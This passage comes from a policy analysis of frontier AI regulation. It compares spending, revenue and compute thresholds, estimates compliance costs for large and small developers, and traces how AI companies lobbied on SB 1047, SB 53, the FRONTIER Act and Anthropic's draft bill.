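Critics of spending thresholds argue that the cost of a model is a poor guide to the size of the company behind it. Expensive buildings are usually put up by large builders, but a small team with investors' money can train an expensive model before it has any customers. Cost is also hard to assign when several companies contribute. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another developer spent $40 million to train, it is unclear which figure a law should use. By one firm's estimate, up to 90 percent of the true cost comes from experiments and failed attempts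 before the final run, so a $100 million threshold covers more start-ups than it seems to.

They also complain that technical thresholds go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters. By 2025, most commercial models were larger than that. A revenue threshold, by contrast, uses a figure that companies already calculate, and companies with revenue can hire lawyers.

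These are good arguments about who can afford to comply, but they leave out who can cause harm. A company with no revenue can train a dangerous model and then give it away, have it stolen, or use it internally for a year before selling anything. Appenzeller and Perault write that a Texas proposal with a revenue threshold of $100 billion would probably still separate start-ups from large companies. When they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned far less than that, so a safety law with that threshold would have missed two of the leading developers.

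A revenue threshold can also cover the wrong company. The California and New York laws count all revenue of a company and its affiliates, so an oil company or a supermarket chain would become a "large frontier developer" as soon as it trained one model with more than 10^26 operations.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use compute to decide whether a model might be dangerous, and money to decide how much work its developer should do. This seems better than relying on either alone. But a developer that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing does not have to publish a safety framework in California or New York, and would avoid both the framework and the audit under the federal bill. Appenzeller and Perault would count that as a success, while someone mainly worried about catastrophe would call it a gap. Dropping the revenue requirement for developers that spend $1 billion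 would close it in the federal bill.

### A start-up with money and few customers

A hypothetical start-up has spent $1.2 billion on AI development in three years and earned $40 million, mostly from companies trying out its product. Its only model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and it sells access to the model in California, New York, Illinois and Europe.

In California the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report with the model, has 15 days to report a serious incident, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. From January 2027 New York will require much the same report but allow only 72 hours to report incidents. The start-up will not have to register there. Illinois also divides developers into frontier and large, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*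 describes basic disclosures for frontier developers and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for large ones. Because its revenue is so low, the start-up would presumably be in the frontier group and would not need an audit.

The EU requires much more. The model is at 20 times the EU's compute threshold, so the start-up, despite having few customers, has to evaluate it, have testers try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find and secure it against theft.

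Under the FRONTIER Act, the start-up would begin in the lowest tier because it meets the spending test but not the revenue test. If it earned another $11 million within the same 36 months, it would become a large developer and, once the law was fully in effect, would have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. Added requirements like these can discourage a firm from growing, but a company that has already spent $1.2 billion is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid an audit unless the audit costs far more than the extra $11 million.

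By contrast, a supermarket chain with $60 billion in annual sales that spent $300 million training a similar model would be a large developer in California and New York, and would have to publish and follow a framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would stay in the lowest tier until it had spent $1 billion on AI, regardless of its sales.

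## What AI rules would cost a large developer and a smaller one

There are few estimates of what an AI rule would cost frontier developers that are not exempt from it. The best-known estimate includes only the cost of paperwork.

### 333 hours a year

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have applied to any company that planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The company would have had to notify the department every quarter, then answer the department's questions within 30 days about its training plans, its protection of model weights and the results of its safety tests. Failure to report carried a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the law firm Mayer Brown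 (2024).

The department expected this work to take 5,000 hours a year in total, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. It described them all as well-resourced, and reasoned that small businesses do not normally have so much computing power. But its definition of a small business allowed up to $47 million in annual revenue, so a start-up with a billion dollars from investors and few customers could have met that definition and still been over the thresholds.

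Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the 5,000 hours by 15, the largest possible number of companies, to get a minimum of 333 hours per company. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. The rule covered reporting the results of safety tests but did not require any tests, so the estimate leaves out the cost of testing. President Trump revoked the underlying order before the rule took effect, so nobody could compare the estimate with real hours.

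Rinehart reports that three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a crypto-payments company that the rule would presumably not have covered, estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

As a check, Rinehart asked three AI models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year. ChatGPT answered 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concluded from these and similar answers that official estimates are systematically too low. But for the Commerce rule, one answer was below the official figure and another was only slightly above it. The answers on California's new privacy rules fit his conclusion better, with Claude and Grok giving 400 to 580 hours for a risk assessment that the state's economists had put at 120. The models also had no records of the work, because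 no company had done it. Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic". Official estimates have a poor record too. He cites a 2018 GAO review in which one agency's estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The dispute hardly matters for frontier developers. At $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists assumed for a lawyer, 333 hours cost about $33,000, or 0.003 percent of $1 billion. Even Wan's highest figure is 0.08 percent.

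The high cost totals in this debate come mostly from rules that cover ordinary businesses. California's economists estimated that the risk assessment would take each business 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, for a cost of $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, the first year would cost $354 million. Rinehart points out that a business without its own compliance staff might have to hire a consultant at about $148 an hour, raising its cost to $17,760. A small firm could therefore pay more than twice as many dollars as a large one for the same work, as well as a larger share of its revenue.

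The legal scholar Kevin Frazier gives a similar example in the podcast interview *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). He says a typical start-up spends about $55,000 a month and might pay outside lawyers $5,000 to update its privacy policy. That is 9 percent of a month's spending. But such a company spends $660,000 a year, about a five-hundredth of what the smallest "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act would spend. His example is a good argument for having a threshold, but it is little evidence of what happens above one.

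### The 17 percent figure for the EU AI Act

An often-quoted estimate is that complying with the EU's AI Act could add up to 17 percent to the cost of AI. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) attributes the estimate to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues and describes it as a share of the total expense of "an AI system". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes it as an overhead on the development costs of "affected AI efforts".

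Neither description refers to a frontier model. In 2021 the Act was still a proposal, and its main duties concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that sell these systems must meet standards for training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk during later negotiations, so a 2021 study could not have estimated their cost.

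The 17 percent figure would not carry over to a much larger project either, because much of the compliance cost is fixed. Yew and colleagues also cite a cost of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems into compliance. If that were 17 percent of a system's development cost, the system would have cost about €2.4 million. A single training run of 10^26 operations costs around 50 times as much, at the rental prices used earlier. Applying 17 percent to a developer that spends $10 billion would give a compliance bill of $1.7 billion, which the original estimate does not support.

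### A safety and audit programme

The FRONTIER Act would require much more than quarterly emails, and there is no comparable official estimate of what its duties would cost. For illustration, we assume that a developer's safety and audit programme costs $20 million a year. That would pay for 40 specialists at $300,000 each, a $3 million audit and $5 million of computing for tests.

The bill's spending floors work out at about $333 million a year for a "large" developer and $3.33 billion for a "very large" one. The share that goes on compliance depends heavily on the assumption:

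| Assumed cost of the programme, per year | Share of spending at the "large" floor | Share of spending at the "very large" floor |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1.5 percent | 0.15 percent |
| $20 million | 6 percent | 0.6 percent |
| $50 million | 15 percent | 1.5 percent |
| $100 million | 30 percent | 3 percent |

In practice the larger company would pay more. It has more models to test and must also hire an independent verification organisation, which would see its full operations and records, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. If the extra work tripled the larger company's cost to $60 million, its share would be 1.8 percent, still less than a third of the smaller company's 6 percent. The larger company would have to spend $200 million to bear the same relative burden.

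The gap is wider as a share of revenue. A developer at the "large" floor may earn as little as $17 million a year, so a $20 million programme would cost more than its annual sales, and the company would have to pay for it with investors' money. For a developer at the "very large" floor, the same programme would cost 1.2 percent of sales.

The critics are probably right that, among companies covered by the bill's heavier duties, the smallest would spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance. That wouldn't necessarily change which companies succeed. A developer that spent 6 percent of its budget on compliance could train with 6 percent less compute, and because performance improves slowly with compute, its model would be almost as good. Spending 30 percent would be a serious handicap. The supporters are right about companies below the spending floor. A company that has spent $900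 million in three years would have to file only the reports required of the lowest tier.

### What a month's delay would cost

Paperwork estimates leave out the time a developer spends waiting for permission, which may cost more than everything else.

If two developers were exactly at the bill's floors and a rule delayed each one's new model by 30 days, the smaller developer would spend $27 million and earn $1.4 million in that time. If it had $100 million in the bank, the delay would use up about a quarter of it. The larger developer would spend $274 million and earn $137 million from models already on sale. It would lose more money, but it could show a lender that it has customers.

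Delay also postpones new sales. If the larger developer expects its new model to add $1 billion a year in sales, a 30-day delay costs it $82 million, four times the assumed cost of a year's safety programme. Large developers therefore have good reason to oppose a slow licence even if it hurts smaller rivals more. If every developer waits equally long, though, much of the harm falls on customers, because nobody can offer them a better model in the meantime.

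The House text of the FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish its report on the day it released the model, so any delay would come mainly from the emergency orders. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

Something similar has already happened under export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Some businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. On 26 June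 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 1 July Anthropic restored wider access to Fable.

A company earning $10 billion a year from the affected models would lose about $520 million in sales over 19 days without them. Anthropic could survive such an interruption because it had raised $65 billion from investors the month before. A start-up whose only model went offline would have no income until the model came back.

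The order applied to one company and left its rivals free to sell, so it is hard to see how it protected the largest developers.

### Theft, fines and refusal

Three other costs are easier to compare as shares of yearly spending. The security figures are invented, and the cost of the refused model comes from the earlier example of a 10^26-operation training run.

| Cost | Developer at the "large" floor | Developer at the "very large" floor |
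|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights, at $10 million plus $1 million per data centre | $12 million for two sites, or 3.6 percent | $30 million for 20 sites, or 0.9 percent |
| Largest possible fine for publishing a safety framework 90 days late | $90 million, or 27 percent | $90 million, or 2.7 percent |
| Refusal to let it release a model that cost $140 million to train | 42 percent | 4.2 percent |

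Larger developers spend more on security, but it takes up a smaller share of their total spending, because every developer needs experts to design its security, however many buildings it has. Regulation causes only part of this cost, because a company that sells access to its model already has a strong reason to stop anyone from stealing it.

The fine in the table is a theoretical maximum. The bill allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day separately, but a court could impose far less. Because the limit is a fixed sum, it threatens a small company more than a large one. The EU's AI Act ties its largest fines to size, at up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. In lawsuits after a disaster, a company worth $500 million could not pay $5 billion in damages, so beyond some point a larger claim makes no difference to it. A richer company would have to pay, so it has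 more reason to buy insurance and take precautions.

The risk of refusal is the cost that most clearly separates a true licence from today's laws. Like delay, refusal would do the most harm to a company with only one model to sell. Suppose investors think a start-up would be worth $2 billion with a licence and $200 million without one. A 5 percent chance of refusal then takes $90 million off its value. The start-up could have trouble raising money even if the authority never refused anyone, because investors could not know that in advance.

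### The first year of California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, long enough to test some of these assumptions against experience, but there seem to be no published figures for what any developer has spent to comply.

The legislature had also removed what was probably the most expensive duty. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), it responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030. The first year therefore provides no evidence of what an audit costs. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that large developers must publish safety frameworks and send the state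 an assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

Leading developers were already doing much of this. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all more than a year before SB 53 became law. Developers also commonly published model cards, which describe a model and its test results. The law firm ZwillGen advised that these documents might need updating because SB 53 requires more specific information. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also required the companies it knew were building the largest models to answer a survey about them.

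The law's added cost for these companies is therefore probably well below the full cost of their safety work. If a developer was already spending $15 million of the assumed $20 million, a law requiring the whole programme adds only $5 million. A newcomer would have to pay for all of it, but it could start by reading the frameworks its larger rivals had published, much as later makers of medical devices benefited from guidelines worked out with the first. It is unclear which effect is larger.

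Before SB 53, a company faced no specific penalty for ignoring its own framework. It now risks up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. The first accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk in its own tests. Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation*, a critical essay, treats the release as the industry's first failure under the new law. OpenAI disputes that it broke the law, and the accusation came from a critic, not the state.

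The case shows that the cost of such a law comes from the commitments developers make. SB 53 holds developers to whatever they wrote in their frameworks, so the cheapest way to lower the risk of a fine is to promise less. A vague framework would cost a small or large developer little, and would do little for safety. The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to promise so little by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

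### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

Some legal scholars expect AI to reduce these costs. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that the cost of complying with regulation will fall to nearly zero. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) make a more cautious argument in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. O'Keefe, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI.

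They expect AI agents to take over computer-based compliance work, such as running safety tests, writing reports, watching for incidents and tracking changes in the law. Some developers already use AI models to look for flaws in other models. In the assumed $20 million programme, the specialists cost $12 million. If AI did three-quarters of their work at almost no cost, the programme would fall to $11 million, or 3.3 percent of spending for the developer at the "large" floor and 0.33 percent for the one at the "very large" floor. The smaller company's share would still be ten times as large, but the difference would matter less.

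Automation would leave other compliance costs in place. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, replace human testers if the law demands humans, or shorten a fixed waiting period. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that forbids a developer to distribute its most advanced model's weights for six months. Automation would therefore help least with delay, which is among the burdens most likely to put a company short of cash out of business.

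LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* concedes that nobody knows when the savings from automation will arrive. In it, O'Keefe and Frazier propose writing an "automatability trigger" into the law, so that a rule takes effect only once a cheap tool for complying with it exists. Their example is a ban on exporting a model's weights without authorisation if the model would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The ban would start one month after the Commerce Secretary found that a tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent. The trigger would limit the cost of compliance for every company, whereas a compute threshold spares small companies but doesn't limit the cost for the others.

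The obvious risk, which they acknowledge, is that dangerous models arrive before the tool does. The accuracy test may make this likely. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous models, an official would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see no misses. Far fewer than 300 such models exist, so the official would have to accept weaker evidence or leave the rule inactive.

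Companies might also train their models to satisfy the tool without making them safer. When Alan Rozenshtein raised this objection in the interview, Frazier replied that companies would have little reason to do it, because nobody would reward them for a good result. That seems inconsistent with the paper, which suggests rewarding companies that use an approved tool with fewer inspections or a presumption that they have complied. The paper does say that a company that manipulated the tool should lose such protection, but an inspector would first have to notice the manipulation.

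If following a rule costs almost nothing, Frazier said, there is little reason to exempt small developers from it. Applying the rule to everyone would also remove the incentive to stay below a threshold. But if the savings turned out smaller than expected, start-ups would have lost their exemption and would have to pay the extra cost. They might even have to buy the compliance tool from a larger rival. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could approve such tools only when several companies sell them, so that no single seller can set the price.

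## How AI companies have acted when regulation was proposed

A company has a reason to ask for a rule that it expects will protect it from rivals. Developers know their own costs better than any outside economist, so their lobbying may reveal who expects to gain from AI regulation, much as railway share prices did before the Interstate Commerce Act. But companies also support rules to look responsible, to please a government or to avoid rules they would like less. Since 2023 the large AI developers have often disagreed with each other about regulation, and they have sometimes changed their positions.

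### Altman asks for a licence

Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He did not want the rules to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, and OpenAI wrote a few days later that work below a significant capability threshold should need no licence or audit. At the same hearing, an executive from IBM, a much older incumbent, opposed a new agency and said government should regulate the uses of AI instead.

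Altman's request fits the critics' theory. OpenAI had the most popular chatbot, and an agency would have needed help from people like OpenAI's staff to design the tests. The exemption for small developers doesn't rule out a selfish motive. In the earlier example of two firms, the large one did best when the licence applied only above a threshold, because its challenger then chose to stay small.

By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. The simplest explanation may be that the new administration disliked licensing. OpenAI also had more strong rivals by then, which might have given it more reason to want a licence as a barrier, but an American licence would have done little to keep customers from using the models of one rival, DeepSeek, because anyone could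 download them.

### Pressure on the EU's AI Act

While Altman was asking the Senate to require licences for AI models, OpenAI was trying to soften the EU's AI Act. According to documents that TIME published in June 2023, OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark within days.

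Other companies wanted weaker rules too. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a European researcher said the industry had pushed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher compute threshold, so that the strictest duties would cover fewer models. Another interviewee was concerned about attempts to shift duties from developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. Large developers would gain from that shift without keeping anyone out of their market, because their customers, many of them much smaller, would bear the cost.

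Mistral, founded only in April 2023, also fought binding duties on general-purpose models, and in November the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position. If OpenAI had expected these duties to protect it from companies like Mistral, it should have welcomed them. More likely, both companies expected the duties to hurt them, though not necessarily equally.

### SB 1047

In 2024 the large developers had to take positions on a bill that might pass, California's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an auditor every year, and the state could have sued those that broke these rules.

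OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill and xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that tells the story from the supporters' side using anonymous sources. Anthropic hesitated and asked legislators to drop a planned oversight office and to let the state sue only once harm had occurred or was imminent. After legislators made changes along these lines in August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

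Many opponents called SB 1047 an attempt at regulatory capture by big AI companies. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, thought that opposition from three of the biggest, OpenAI, Meta and Google, proved those critics "exactly wrong". The companies' opposition counts against the idea that they were behind the bill, but it doesn't show that smaller rivals would have suffered less. In the two-firm example, the large firm would oppose a licence costing each firm $20 million, even though it hurts the small one far more. The opposition to SB 1047 suggests that the three companies didn't expect the bill to weaken their rivals by enough to make up for their own costs.

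Investors in start-ups also fought the bill. Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public campaign, and Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election, apparently lobbied against it too. Nearly all start-ups were far below the bill's threshold, but the bill could still hurt those that depended on a model a larger company gave away. Meta, for example, might stop giving away Llama if it became liable for what other people did with the model. Investors may also have expected some of their companies to grow past the threshold.

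The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Alexander doubted that anyone held this view. During the campaign, opponents had demanded guarantees that only big companies would bear the costs, and supporters had gladly offered them.

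### SB 53

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mostly on disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only frontier developer among the bill's supporters. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Three more, including CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it, though the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after recent changes to the bill.

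Lobbying through trade groups makes it harder to tell what each company wants. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counts Google and Meta among its members, but a trade group's position may reflect the views of its most worried member or a compromise among all its members. A company can also stay silent on a popular bill and let its trade group oppose it.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. Besides dropping audits and raising the revenue threshold, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took away the attorney general's power to change the definition of a covered developer. The higher threshold, and simpler reports for developers below it, helped smaller companies, but most of the other changes made the law easier on the largest ones. An industry that wanted the law to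 keep out newcomers would have had little reason to ask for a weaker version.

Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 required. It argued that a law would stop developers from cutting back on safety to compete. The argument could be sincere, but Salop and Scheffman's theory would also predict it from a company whose rivals would have to change more than it would. Those rivals would be other large developers, since the law exempts smaller ones from its heavier duties.

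*Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked draft that blamed laws like California's SB 53 on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture of this kind normally keeps out smaller competitors, but SB 53 requires very little of them.

### Three proposals in five weeks

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei called for a government agency that could block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The outside evaluator in that plan could not stop a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

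The federal government then acted without waiting for a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued the export order that led Anthropic to disable its Fable and Mythos models. Officials also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with them (Smillie, 2026).

Companies complained that the rules were unclear. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that neither an undefined federal process nor a patchwork of state laws would work. He praised the California, New York and Illinois laws, including the audits that Illinois requires, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits. He warned that differing state laws would divert resources, especially at start-ups. But the laws he praised exempt start-ups from their heavier duties, so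 a single standard would mainly benefit large developers like OpenAI, unless other states cover smaller companies.

The complaint about improvised federal action had support outside the industry. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the Fable incident clearly showed the need for a transparent and legally sound way to handle such risks. On this point, the companies and the public may well have the same interest.

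In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman suggested a US-led international forum that would set standards and give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee.

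All three men wanted outside testing of frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers.

The threshold determines whether start-ups would have to go through it. The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The hypothetical start-up in the earlier section, which spent about $400 million a year and had few customers, would be exempt. A challenger would therefore have to be very large before any of the duties applied, although all of them could then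 apply at once.

Altman's forum could affect smaller companies more directly. If access to frontier models depended on following its rules, a start-up that only built products on other companies' models might have to comply too. The effect would depend largely on who wrote the rules, and Altman suggested government representatives, independent technical experts and others.

### Anthropic's draft bill

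On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said that it represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was weaker than the framework in several ways:

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
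| Evaluators | Government publishes standards for them and explores licensing them | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including direct orders from an agency and fast lawsuits | The department has to persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Congress overrides them narrowly, and only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Congress overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
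| Later changes | An agency reviews at least once a year which developers to cover | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Under the draft, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The government could then seek to block the model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

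Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators and on blocking models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft told judges to decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not tell them to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

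Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on company security and ways of handling models that escape containment.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as legislation, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the clause on state laws so that states could, for example, still set standards for evaluators. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that the government never uses the power, but said that courts should guard against abuse. He added that the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider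 them.

Cimino compared the court process to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even for workplaces, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

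In December Amodei said he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

Hashim explains the draft as Anthropic protecting itself after the government had treated it capriciously. The timing fits that explanation. Blocking a model was still a fairly abstract idea when Amodei published the framework, two days before the Commerce Department's order, but it no longer was by October. Hashim's explanation is close to McChesney's account, in which firms lobby mainly to fend off threats.

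The draft's weak points would not keep competitors out. If the draft reflects a company putting its own interests first, the danger is lax enforcement, as it was with Boeing. Licensed evaluators and a stronger agency would probably have made it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal lobbying reports show that AI companies have rapidly increased their spending. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic went from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but that total covers all its lobbying, on subjects from privacy to tax. These sums are small for the industry; OpenAI's 2024 total is about an eightieth of the estimated cost of one training run of 10^26 operations.

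The lobbying reports list the bills that a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. Readers therefore can't tell from the reports whether a company spent $1 million to weaken a licensing requirement or to get it passed.

People and companies in the AI industry have funded opposing sides in the debate over regulation. In August 2025 the start-up investor Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national policy with light rules, and the first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Stigler's theory treats an industry as a group with a common interest, but AI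 companies do not seem to agree on what that interest is.

### Influence that leaves fewer records

Much of the industry's influence never appears in spending reports. To study how this influence works, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Most of the experts worked in American universities, research organisations and advocacy groups. Two were congressional staffers, one current and one former. Four interviews were with people in the EU or the UK.

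| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers work on | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meeting officials and commenting on proposals | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling which facts policymakers see | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

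The experts mostly feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Wei and colleagues contrast this with the public debate, which has focused mainly on incumbents seeking strict rules to keep out rivals. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, but many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

The numbers count the interviews that mentioned a channel and don't measure how much that channel changed policy. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly by referral and convenience, and showed them a list of possible channels, which probably prompted some answers. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. They can help identify channels to investigate, but they cannot show whether a particular company got what it wanted.

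Wei and colleagues also cite a count of lobbyists working on AI in the United States, which rose by 120 percent in 2023. Industry had hired 85 percent of these lobbyists. Even if the companies disagree with one another, an official is likely to hear far more from them than from anyone else.

### What support for a rule can mean

Support from a large developer is even harder to interpret than opposition. The developer may expect an advantage over its rivals, worry about the risks, or want to replace stricter rules. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the states will pass laws costing it $50 million a year, an expected cost of $30 million a year. A federal law that costs it $20 million a year and overrides the state laws would save it $10 million a year on average. The developer should therefore support the federal law even if it expects no advantage over its rivals and has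 no interest in safety.

One way to test whether a company supports a law to escape state regulation is to see whether it still supports the law without the clause that overrides the states. SB 53 overrides only local rules within California, so this motive cannot explain why Anthropic backed it, though the company may have feared a stricter California law later. The October draft is more open to this suspicion. Cimino gave another reason for its override clause, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that does not limit state or federal regulation.

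Seeing how a company responds to safety measures that burden it but not its rivals would help distinguish sincere concern from a search for advantage. A company that is mainly worried about the risks should accept a strict evaluator it did not choose. In its framework, Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so one test is whether Anthropic still supports this once the proposal is in a bill that could pass. A company looking for an advantage would be more likely to ask for requirements that it already meets and its competitors don't.

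Internal documents would be better evidence than any public statement. In North Carolina, the dentists' complaints showed they were mostly worried about cheap competition. Similar evidence about an AI company would be a memo estimating how many rivals a licence would remove or how long it would delay them. Such documents usually come out only through lawsuits or investigations.

Share prices are little help in judging how investors expected California's SB 1047 and SB 53 to affect AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when legislators voted on the bills, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so an AI safety bill would barely move their shares.

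The challengers' behaviour may be easier to observe. If licensing protects the largest developers, companies just below a threshold should fight hardest to raise it, and investors should become less willing to fund them as they approach it. Mistral's interest in a higher European threshold fits the first prediction. Testing the second would require comparing how much money such companies raise before and after a law takes effect, and no AI law has been in force long enough for a good comparison.

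## Evidence on inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

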